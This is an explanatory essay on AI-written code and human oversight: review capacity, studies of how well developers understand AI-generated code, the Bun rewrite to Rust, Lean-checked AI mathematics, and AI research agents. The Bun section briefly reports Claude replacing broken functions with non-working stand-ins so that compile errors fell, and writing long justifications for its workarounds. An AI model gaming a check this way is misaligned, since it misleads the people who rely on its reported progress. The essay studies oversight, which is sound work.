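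It therefore seems better to reserve senior approval for changes that could do serious or irreversible damage, whether a person or an AI wrote them. A rule for "AI-assisted changes" would depend on engineers to declare their use of AI, and someone who had only asked an AI tool a question might not think to declare it. If AI-assisted changes go wrong more often than others, they deserve a closer look, but correcting a typing error in a page title still needs less scrutiny than changing the payment system.

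Amazon's remedy for the December incident included mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Quinn objected that such review requires the people the company has been laying off. Amazon cut roughly 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, although Roytburg notes that the October cuts fell mostly on middle managers. The number of reviewers Amazon lost is not public, but even a company that keeps all its reviewers can run short of them when AI increases the amount of code to review.

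### How much time each change gets

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target for engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a set of proposed changes that a developer submits for review, and merging it adds those changes to the main version of the program.

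The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer wrote 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 by April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

AI use may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and adjusted for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate is an increase of 1.46 times, which is still uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily. The raw figure of 2.09 matters more for reviewers, though, because they face every pull request, whatever its cause.

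A team that submits 100 changes a week and spends 30 minutes reviewing each one needs 50 hours for review. If it submits 2.09 times as many changes and its reviewers still have 50 hours, each change gets about 14 minutes. The changes may also be longer. The median pull request at the company grew from 35 to 61 lines, and if the team's changes grew by the same proportion, its reviewers would have to read about 3.6 times as fast.

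They could instead keep spending 30 minutes on each change they read and leave 109 of the 209 unread. Or they could spend 30 minutes on each of the 50 riskiest changes and a little over nine minutes on each of the others. They would then need to identify the riskiest changes before reading them, and the system a change affects is a reasonable first guide to its risk.

Requiring senior approval would make the shortage worse. If ten engineers each submit ten changes a week and only two of them are senior, those two have to review the other eight engineers' 80 changes. At half an hour per change, that takes each of them 20 hours a week. At 2.09 times the volume, it would take almost 42 hours, leaving no time for their own work.

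### How the company coped

The number of pull requests at the company grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer doubled. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a reviewer commented on fell from about 39% to 21%. Over the same period, the share that AI tools reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

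If these shares apply to the same periods as the growth in volume, then for every 100 pull requests in early 2025, of which 11 had no human review, there were 310 by the end of the period, of which about 99 had none. The number with a written comment would have risen from 39 to about 65, so reviewers as a group commented on more code than before, but the number of pull requests grew faster.

The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Approval fatigue could produce this pattern, but so could careful reviewers who found nothing to criticise. He and colleagues also found that pull requests the company had labelled as AI-authored took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a decision than others by the same author in the same month, and received about 9% more human comments. When people did review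 AI-authored code, they do not seem to have approved it with less scrutiny than other code.

### What stable revert rates leave open

A revert undoes an earlier change, often because that change caused a problem. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly at the company. The share that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues regard as essentially flat. Merge rates are a weak measure of quality, because reviewers who become more lenient will merge more bad code.

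Revert rates are more informative, but they depend on two things. If d is the share of changes that are defective and s is the share of those defects that developers notice and revert, then, leaving aside reverts made for other reasons,

revert rate = d × s

Very different values of d can therefore produce the same revert rate, as these invented figures show.

| Defective changes (d) | Defects that developers notice and revert (s) | Revert rate |
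|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% |
| 4% | 50% | 2% |
| 8% | 25% | 2% |

If the company started in the second row and people then read less of the code, they might notice fewer defects, and quality could fall as in the third row without changing the revert rate. Developers might also repair a fault with a new pull request instead of reverting the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose to an estimated 2.6 times their earlier level, compared with 1.8 times for all pull requests. He and colleagues could not tell whether these fixes addressed old faults or new ones in AI-written code.

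But none of this shows that quality fell. The AI reviewers may have caught errors that people used to miss, and some of the extra bug fixes may have cleared a backlog. He and colleagues also found that in the week after merging an AI-authored pull request, developers were more likely than usual to submit a bug fix in the same part of the codebase, but also more likely, by almost the same margin, to submit a new feature. This suggests that they were busier rather than repairing more damage, although colleagues might have made some of the repairs, or faults might have surfaced months later.

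He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they cannot rule out hidden problems. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with many new codebases and no limit on spending for AI tools. Even a stable failure rate means more failures as the number of changes grows. If 2% of changes are reverted, 100 changes lead to two reverts and 310 lead to about six.

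A better test of quality would be to have engineers thoroughly examine random samples of merged changes from before and after the increase, without telling them when each change was made or whether AI wrote it. The company would need engineers who understand the code well enough to find its faults, and it may have fewer of them if it relies on AI to write the code.

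## Experiments on how well developers understand AI-written code

In 1985 the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the essential knowledge about a program is a theory that its programmers hold. They know how the program's parts serve its purpose, why they built it as they did, and what a change might break. Code and documents carry only part of this knowledge. For example, someone who reads an online shop's code can see that it rounds the tax on each item separately, but not whether the law requires this or a programmer found it convenient, so they cannot tell whether it is safe to change.

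Programmers build at least some of this theory while they write the code. If an AI system writes it for them, they may have a working program they can't explain, in which case their cognitive debt grows even though nothing seems wrong.

### Technical, cognitive and intent debt

*From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes a team of students on Storey's entrepreneurship course who built software quickly until week eight, when simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code. When Storey talked to them, she found that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

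Storey distinguishes three kinds of debt that such a team can build up. In the online shop, code that tangles tax and refunds together is technical debt. If nobody on the team can explain how the two interact, the team has cognitive debt. If nobody recorded that the law requires the rounding, the team has intent debt, a lack of recorded goals, constraints and reasons. Each kind tends to add to the others. New staff struggle to learn a purpose that nobody recorded, and people who misunderstand a system are more likely to make its code worse.

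AI can tidy code and write tests, so it may reduce technical debt while increasing the other two. A well-built program can then still be hard for its team to change safely. Storey expects the members of a team to understand enough of a system between them, but doesn't expect any one person to understand all of it. Warning signs include changes with surprising effects, parts of the system that people avoid touching, and dependence on one colleague who knows how it all works.

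The student team is only one case, and it might have got stuck without AI too. Experiments isolate the effect of AI better, but so far they have mostly measured what individuals understand shortly after finishing a program, rather than what a team knows a year later.

### Finding faults in self-written and generated code

Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, tested whether people understand code less well if a language model helped them produce it. The 35 participants were students, university staff and professional developers with at least basic knowledge of Java. Each participant wrote one short program alone, produced another with the help of a chat model, and only read the description of a third. This crossover design let the researchers compare each person's results across conditions. The tasks were to remove a line break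 from the end of a text, convert percentages into grades, and calculate invoices. Oertel and colleagues varied the task order and which task went with which condition.

Participants did not know they would be tested on comprehension. After they submitted their programs, the experimenter inserted faults by hand, such as a number off by one, a reversed condition or a minus in place of a plus. Participants then looked for four faults in each of their two programs and five in a ready-made solution to the third task, without other resources.

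| | Self-written | Generated with AI | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% (124 of 140) | 80% (112 of 140) | 66.9% (117 of 175) |
| Average time spent looking | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Time per fault found, adjusted | 32.5 s | 41.6 s | 87.2 s |
| Correct code marked as faulty, as a share of all markings | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

On average, participants were 20% faster with self-written code than with generated code and found 11% more faults. In absolute terms, the 35 participants found 12 more faults, or about one extra for every three people.

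Oertel and colleagues combined speed and accuracy into one measure, the time per fault found. It was 21.7% shorter for self-written code than for generated code (p = 0.043), but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 38%, so the true difference could be trivial or quite large. The difference between generated and unseen code is much clearer, with 52.3% less time per fault for generated code (p < 0.001). Prompting a model and fitting its output into a program evidently teaches people a good deal about the code.

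The results for unseen code matter for oversight because a colleague who reviews an AI-assisted change has often never seen the code before. In this experiment, people new to the code missed a third of the faults in a very short program, even though they knew it had some. A real reviewer would not know that the program had faults, but could run it and ask its author questions.

Whether the loss of understanding is worth accepting depends on what happens to the code later. Participants took 14 minutes 31 seconds to produce a program with the model and 24 minutes 41 seconds without it. The model saved them about ten minutes, but they took 30 seconds longer when they later looked for faults. The time saved would make up for the delay in about 20 such searches, but this ignores the extra faults they missed, and a single missed fault in a payment system could easily take more than ten minutes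 to deal with.

Participants don't seem to have spent any of the time they saved on extra checking. Screen recordings showed no obvious difference in how they verified the two programs, and ten people said they had checked the generated code only superficially. One described finishing as soon as the tests passed.

Participants who relied heavily on the model understood less. Those whose final program contained more of the model's lines took longer per fault, as did those who copied more of the task description into their prompts. Oertel and colleagues treat such copying as a sign of low engagement. People who did both were even slower than the two separate effects would suggest. However, the researchers had not planned this analysis, and participants may have copied more of a task description because they found the task confusing, so poor understanding could be a cause of heavy reliance as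 well as a result.

The experiment was also limited because each task required only one method, a small unit of a program, and participants looked for faults in the same session. The gap might be wider after six months, or it might nearly disappear because people forget their own code too. Participants said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in self-written programs and 34% in generated ones, and finding a fault from memory does not require much understanding of the program.

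Oertel and colleagues also used a modest model, Qwen3-32B, which they ran on their own hardware with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. In ten trials, it never solved the grading task on the first attempt from the description alone. Correcting its mistakes may have taught participants something about the code. With a better model, participants would have had less to correct and might have learned less, although they might also have found its code easier to follow.

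### Learning a new library with AI

Developers who check AI-written code also need to know the tools it uses. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) studied how 52 developers learned Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. All used Python regularly, but none had used Trio. Half could use an assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could see their code and write complete solutions. The others had only the instructions and web search. Both groups had up to 35 minutes for two tasks and then took a quiz without AI.

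Anthropic, the AI company where Tamkin works, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without AI averaged 67%. The difference is about three-quarters of a standard deviation (d = 0.738, p = 0.010). The AI group finished about two minutes faster, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.391). Four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI completed it.

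The gap was largest on questions about debugging, the skill a reviewer needs to work out why code fails. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned from its own mistakes, since its median participant ran into three errors, compared with one in the AI group. Five participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues similarly felt that their programming mistakes had shown them where to look for faults.

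Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and identified six ways of using the AI.

| How people used the AI | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
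| Left all the code to the AI | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Asked a few questions, then left the code to the AI | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the AI repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

People who asked the AI for explanations or concepts scored about as well as the group without AI, or better. This suggests that people can use AI without learning less, but the score of 86% comes from only two people. Participants also chose how to use the AI. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) points out that random assignment shows that access to AI caused the lower average score, but the comparison between ways of using it is only descriptive. Curious people may ask more questions and might have learned more under any conditions.

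Goedecke's blog post *How does AI impact skill formation?* noted that readers were treating the experiment as proof that AI makes people "slower and dumber". The experiment does not show that AI made people slower, since the AI group was slightly faster. It also measured only what people learned about one library, Trio, in about an hour, after the researchers had told them to work as fast as possible. Developers who needed Trio for their jobs would have had more reason to learn it. The experiment did not test whether experienced people lose skills they already have.

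### Coding agents compared with a chatbot

Both of these experiments used chat assistants, so participants still had to move code into their programs, whereas a coding agent edits the files itself. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web version of a game similar to tic-tac-toe. They randomly assigned each student either an agent or a chatbot that could not see the student's code and offered only general snippets of up to five lines. The experiment therefore compares students who had AI write the program with students who wrote most of it themselves with some help.

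After up to 50 minutes of work, the students answered 12 questions about their own code. They then had 20 minutes to add new features, such as a reset button. For this part, everyone could use only the chatbot.

Students with the agent finished the first task faster and more accurately but did much worse on the questions (p < 0.002, d > 0.80). They did not do much better at adding features, although they started from programs that worked better. When Balepur and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the first program, the agent group did worse. This adjusted result is less reliable than the direct comparison because the agent affected the quality of the first program, so adjusting for it undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.

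Half the questions tested whether students could recall what their code contained, which favours people who had typed it. The agent group also did worse at explaining what a piece of code was for, but had no clear disadvantage in predicting how the website would behave if someone changed a piece of code. Maintenance depends heavily on such predictions, so the overall result may exaggerate the practical harm. But each student answered at most three prediction questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a difference.

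A manager cannot tell from a working program whether its author understands it. Among students who had the agent, those who knew little about web programming submitted programs as accurate as their more knowledgeable peers' programs, but understood them less well. Students who pasted text into their prompts or accepted the agent's edits automatically also understood less, much like the heavy users in Oertel and colleagues' experiment. Students preferred the agent even though they reported understanding less with it.

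Two smaller studies, which Oertel and colleagues summarise, found less harm on average. In Qiao and colleagues' study, 15 people changed an existing program using GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. They performed better with it but did not understand the program any better. Alakmeh and colleagues studied 21 people and found no major difference in comprehension between those with and without AI. However, those who let the AI steer their work did well only while they had it, and struggled to explain the code or apply what they had learned elsewhere.

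These results are weak evidence that AI does no harm, because small studies often miss real differences. For instance, a comparison of two groups of ten people would detect an effect as large as Shen and Tamkin's only about a third of the time.

### How teams try to keep their understanding

None of these experiments followed a team that has to maintain a large system for years. The best evidence about such teams comes from practitioners' own accounts. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (Tavantzis, Trinkenreich and colleagues, 2026) reviews 76 sources, mostly articles by people who work in software. It shows which practices people recommend, but not how common those practices are or how well they work.

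One recommendation is to keep each change small enough to review. One developer, for example, never generates more code than they can review in a sitting. Small changes are easier to understand and undo, but they do not solve the shortage of reviewers' time, because ten small changes take about as long to read as one large change of the same length. A reviewer who sees only small pieces may still miss what they add up to, such as three new functions that all calculate delivery fees slightly differently.

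Teams also record the reasons for a design. A useful record covers what problem the change solves, why the team chose this approach, which alternatives it rejected and which unusual cases it knows about. In the online shop, the next developer would know not to change the rounding if the record included one sentence about the tax law. Storey advises writing this down when the team makes the decision, because people may not be able to reconstruct it later.

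These records can also help AI agents. In Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026), *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, a developer points out that people learn some of a project's history by asking colleagues, which an agent cannot do. Some teams therefore write known pitfalls and past constraints into their agents' instructions.

Having AI write the records is risky. A model can describe what the code does, but if nobody recorded why it was written that way, the model may invent a convincing reason. Storey warns that AI-written documentation can make a team appear to understand a system when it doesn't.

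Some practitioners require developers to explain AI-generated code before merging it into the main program. The explanation has to cover how the code works normally, how it can fail and why they chose this approach. One developer's setup has the agent quiz people about the code and block the change until they can explain it. If an explanation is poor, Tavantzis and colleagues advise teams to fill the gap in understanding before merging, rather than reject the change. They also advise against using comprehension scores to judge individuals, because people would then hide what they don't know.

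The people who did best in Shen and Tamkin's experiment asked questions after the AI had written their code, which slightly supports requiring authors to explain their code. But the requirement could become another approval step that checks nothing if authors paste in an AI-written explanation. A short conversation is harder to fake. For example, a reviewer might ask what would happen to a refund if the shop rounded tax on the whole order, and an author who understands the code should be able to work it out.

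Another suggestion is that developers retype generated code instead of pasting it, to understand it better. Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who retyped code and people who pasted it. The groups were small, but typing code without thinking about it probably does little good.

All of these practices take time, so some practitioners apply them more thoroughly to riskier code. One source calls for particularly strong human ownership of code that handles logins, payments, data deletion or changes to a database's structure. Others accept understanding less about prototypes they will soon throw away. This seems sensible, as long as someone notices when a prototype starts being used as a product.

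### Handing maintenance back to AI

Some teams no longer try to understand all their code. Lyu and colleagues interviewed 20 people who build coding agents, most of them at large technology companies, and surveyed another 80. One interviewee had written no code in six months but had probably submitted more than 100,000 lines. Another said that a week's changes used to be a few hundred lines but could now be 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had "started to give up" reading them.

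When such code fails, some developers have an AI agent diagnose and repair the problem, then run tests to check that existing features still work. Of the 12 practices in Lyu and colleagues' survey, this one got the lowest rating, with 53.9% of respondents calling it effective. The researchers conclude that this practice "bypassed rather than repaid" the debt.

The repair may well work, but the team understands the system no better than before, and the program now contains another change that nobody has studied. This makes the next fault harder for a person to diagnose, so the team has more reason to hand it to the agent again. This can go on for as long as the agent succeeds. Six participants in the study by Oertel and colleagues described cases where it failed. They pasted in error messages, received new code that also failed, and ended up with neither a solution nor a better understanding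 of the problem.

At that point someone has to learn the system from scratch, possibly during an outage. One practitioner in the review by Tavantzis and colleagues estimated that a fault which takes ten minutes to fix when somebody understands the system can take four hours when nobody does. The team also depends on its AI supplier. Lyu and colleagues report that an update to the underlying model can change how an agent behaves even if the team has changed nothing.

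Deferring the work can still be reasonable. Suppose a developer could understand a new part of a system in 10 hours now, or in 40 hours later, when the code is unfamiliar. Counting only working time, waiting takes fewer hours on average if the chance that anyone will ever need to understand that part is below 25%. If the need would arise during an outage as damaging as the loss of another 160 hours of work, waiting is better only if the chance is below 5%. Waiting therefore often makes sense for a team testing an idea it will probably abandon, but probably not for a team that runs a payment system.

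Many teams make this choice less deliberately. One interviewee compared AI-generated code to a landmine that might eventually explode, yet felt they had no choice but to keep moving.

Others think developers will need to understand less code in future. One interviewee compared AI to compilers, which translate code into instructions for a machine. Programmers at first distrusted compilers and wanted to check the machine code, but most eventually stopped writing machine code. On this view, reading AI-generated code will come to seem just as unnecessary.

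The analogy with a compiler is imperfect because a compiler follows fixed rules, and the programmer can still read the original code, which defines exactly what the machine should do. A request in ordinary language usually leaves gaps. For example, a developer who asks for a checkout page may not have thought about how to round tax. A language model fills these gaps with assumptions that may differ from one attempt to the next.

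The interviewee who made the comparison also proposed a way to make it more accurate. A team would keep its specifications, tests and constraints and have AI regenerate the code when necessary, for instance to use newer libraries. In the survey, 67.1% of respondents rated this approach effective. Developers could forget many details of a particular version of the code, but they would still have to understand what the system should do and why. If nobody has written the tax rule into the specification or the tests, the shop's regenerated code could round tax incorrectly and still pass every test.

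## Tests and proofs in place of human reading

A team can safely leave AI-written work unread only if something else will expose its mistakes. In May 2026 a software engineer relied on existing tests to accept about a million lines of AI-written code, far more than he could have read. In October OpenAI published hundreds of AI-written mathematics manuscripts. About two-fifths of the main results have proofs that a computer can check. In an experiment in the summer of 2026, AI agents had no comparable check for their research, and experts rejected both papers they wrote.

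### How one engineer rewrote Bun

Bun is a set of tools for running JavaScript programs, installing the software they depend on and packaging them for release. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory themselves when a program no longer needs it. If they forget, the program uses more and more memory. If they release memory too early or twice, the program can crash. Bun had many such bugs. The Rust language releases memory automatically, and its compiler detects many of these mistakes and rejects the code that contains them.

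*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner moved all 535,496 lines of Bun's Zig code to Rust in 11 days with an early version of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's developer prices, and he thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do it by hand. Anthropic has owned Bun since December 2025 and employs Sumner, so he has an interest in making the model look good.

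Sumner ran about 50 automated workflows, with up to 64 instances of Claude working at once. He first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a guide. He tried the process on three files before extending it to all 1,448. One instance of Claude translated each file, two others reviewed the translation for faults, and a fourth made the corrections. The reviewers did not see the translator's reasoning and were told to assume the code was wrong. In one change, they found code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

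Claude finished the translation in about two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, but none of it worked yet. The compiler reported about 16,000 errors, which the workflows grouped by file and divided among the instances of Claude. The next problems to fix were the failures in Bun's test suite. The tests are written in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, and do not depend on the language Bun is written in, so they worked for both versions. On Linux, the suite had about 60,000 tests containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. Within two days of the first full run, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

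The tests and the old program together determined almost everything the new one should do. For example, Claude did not have to decide how Bun should respond to a damaged file, because the Zig version already had a response.

Sumner made the remaining decisions. He chose to translate everything at once instead of piece by piece, and to copy the old code's structure even where a Rust programmer would normally write it differently. When he saw a recurring fault, he changed the workflow's instructions rather than fixing the code by hand. He merged the new version once every test passed on all six platforms and he had confirmed the tests were really running. He was therefore on the loop while the workflows ran and in the loop for the merge.

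Sumner also compared a lot of the new code with the old himself. But the change added 1,009,272 lines. At 500 lines an hour, reading them would take about 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work, so he can only have read a small part before the merge. Copying the old structure probably limited the team's cognitive debt, since engineers who knew the Zig code could find their way around the Rust version, though Sumner gives only his impression of this.

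### Faults that passed every test

The rewrite is known to have broken 19 things that had worked before. In one case, a line of Zig checked a condition and also added a file to a list. Claude translated it into a line of Rust that looks almost the same, but Rust leaves such lines out of the version that users get. As a result, some web pages stopped updating properly while developers were editing them. In another case, Claude left a placeholder where the Zig code had set a size. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, which some real projects exceeded.

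The AI reviewers had missed these faults too. They were instances of the model that had written the code, so they may have shared its misunderstandings.

Sumner says the team has fixed all 19 regressions. That is a small number for such a large program, but it includes only faults found by early July, when Bun's official release still used Zig. On 19 July the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) noted that the latest release dated from 12 May and that the Rust version was available only as a preview. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had used the Rust version since June, and Willison found evidence of this in his own copy. The new code was therefore on a great many computers, but they all used it to run the same program, so faults in features that Claude Code does not need would not show up.

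About 4% of the new code is also in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler does not enforce all its memory rules. Many of these sections connect Bun to C and C++ libraries, so some will always remain. The team has since added more checks, including a tool that continuously feeds varied input to Bun's parsers (the parts that read code and data files). After 100 billion runs, the tool had led to around 15 proposed fixes, which people review.

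A program can pass all its tests and still be unfit for use because the tests leave out something users need. The old version of Bun leaked about 3 MB of memory each time a program used it to bundle a particular project. After 2,000 builds it was using 6.7 GB, compared with 0.6 GB for the new version. Tests can also contain a mistake, such as the wrong rule for rounding tax, and then only an incorrect program will pass.

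An AI system may also satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner's workflows had to make the code compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with stand-ins that did not do the job, so the error count alone would have overstated its progress. Claude had also started to write long comments justifying its workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph of justification, and the problem stopped within hours.

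A failing test may be a sign of improvement, and only someone who knows why the test exists can tell whether to change the program or the test. For example, one test required Bun to report an error when it read data nested 25,000 levels deep. The Rust version failed because it needed less memory for each level and could read the data.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Unlike tests, which cover only the cases that someone thought to include, a mathematical proof covers every case. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The author writes the theorem as a formal statement in which every term has an exact definition. Each step of the proof must follow, by fixed rules, from axioms, definitions or theorems that Lean has already checked. A small program called the kernel checks each step and rejects the proof if any step fails. The kernel applies the same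 checks whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, and however they found it.

If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from the axioms, unless the kernel itself has a bug. A reader still has to check that the author has not added a convenient axiom or used Lean's keyword "sorry", which marks a step as unfinished.

The reader also has to confirm that the statement means what its author intended. Suppose a company wants to prove that its spending never exceeds its income, and writes this in Lean as "income minus spending is at least 0". If it uses natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), Lean calculates 3 − 5 as 0, because no natural number is negative. The statement is then true of every company, including one that spends more than it earns, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

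Checking a statement usually takes much less reading than checking a proof. In August 2026 OpenAI released ten results with Lean proofs in a 249-page document, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. To know whether the ten theorems are true, someone who trusts Lean needs to read only the formal statements and the definitions they use. But producing the formal proof can take an enormous amount of work. Epoch AI, a research organisation, cites an 18-page proof that took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep result that nobody had yet formalised.

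Lean also does not check the version of the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a simple theorem:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 for every x ≥ −1

They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a proof that wrongly rewrites the left-hand side as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0, the left-hand side is 1 but this product is −1. The correct form is (x − 1)²(x + 1), which cannot be negative when x is at least −1. When they asked the model to put the faulty proof into Lean, it returned a correct proof instead. Lean accepted that proof, which confirms the theorem but not the proof they supplied.

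In September OpenAI announced a solution, with a Lean proof, to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. Bastounis and colleagues found several places where the Lean proof differs from the paper. One estimate in the paper uses four extra derivatives of a function (measures of how it changes), but the Lean proof needs five, so the paper claims slightly more than Lean has checked.

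Bastounis and colleagues do not say that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Mathematicians can therefore have confidence in the theorem, but they still have to check the paper, where they would look for ideas to use elsewhere. Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no algorithm can faithfully translate all mathematical prose. An expert can still check a particular translation.

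### The checked and unchecked manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. If each family has one main result, about 156 have a Lean proof and about 216 do not.

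OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing them because of a sign error (such as a plus in place of a minus). Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI also revised 14 others. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, OpenAI says an internal audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals.

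Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or repairable. But he also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is most concerned about the proofs Lean has not checked. Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This would have helped mathematicians decide where to start, since the abstracts alone fill about 40 pages.

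Even when a result has a Lean proof, people have to decide whether it is new and worth knowing. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field, and found only seven relevant and only one formally verified. Lean also cannot detect whether a result uses ideas from other papers without properly citing them. Scientific American reported that the results OpenAI released in August all had Lean proofs, but that experts found two of the most exciting had used ideas from recent papers in this way.

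Mathematicians also disagreed about the quality of the October manuscripts. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of them AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them. Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile thought the ones he read were better at citing other authors. Michael Douglas of Harvard called the day of the release the start of a new era. These views are compatible, because a correct and important result can be badly written. But people learn little from a proof they cannot follow, except that the theorem is true. Melissa Lee of Monash University wrote that a colleague could not understand the manuscript on one of their favourite problems.

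OpenAI took less responsibility for the October manuscripts than for the August ones. In the August announcement, *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, OpenAI's staff accepted responsibility for the correctness of a model's arguments. In October the company called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that those without Lean proofs might contain errors, which left much of the checking to outside mathematicians.

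OpenAI handled a later claim differently. In late October it said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. Hindustan Times reports that the company is keeping the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it. The committee reportedly wants to be convinced before releasing it. Keeping the proof private spares mathematicians from reading it if it is wrong, but also prevents them from finding an error that the committee misses.

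### Research questions with no mechanical check

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on questions whose answers no program can score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the structure of the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works with tables no longer resemble the data it started with.

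Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and access to powerful chips. The agents could not look up the original findings. The researchers who wrote the original papers, and who had spent months on the same questions, then graded the agents' papers as if they were conference submissions.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faults on rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. Kirgis and colleagues only fixed a bug in the software that ran the agents, extended the deadline by a day and asked for more readable drafts. Yet the authors scored the papers 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") out of 6.

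The authors objected that the agents had chosen data and experiments without good reason, drawn conclusions that did not follow, contributed little that was new, and written unclearly. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

Before they finished, the agents sent drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections, and their own AI reviewer never recommended acceptance. But the agents mostly responded by adding caveats or narrowing their claims rather than redesigning the research. A compiler error is easier to act on, because it points to a line of code and compiling again shows whether the repair worked. To act on the criticism that the data are hand-picked, an agent has to judge which data would convince an expert,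 which is much like weighing the evidence in a police assessment.

These are only two case studies, and the results may not apply to other kinds of research. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, which could have made them harsher. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. They got similar results when they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, but they could not properly test Fable 5, the model behind the Bun rewrite, because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in AI research.

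### Where people's understanding is still needed

The cases differ most clearly in whether people could define success in advance in a form a machine could check. Such a definition is a specification, and checking work against it is verification. Bun's tests and old code formed a detailed specification, and a theorem in Lean specifies exactly what a proof must establish. Nobody could have specified in advance which findings would answer the two research questions well.

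It may also matter that Sumner used a stronger model, spent more than 50 times as much on it and watched the work throughout. But money was probably not the main obstacle for the research agents, because both left more than half of their model budget unspent. Kirgis and colleagues also cite agents that beat human experts at AI research tasks with a fixed score, such as improving the training of a small language model. This supports the view that a mechanical check accounts for much of the difference.

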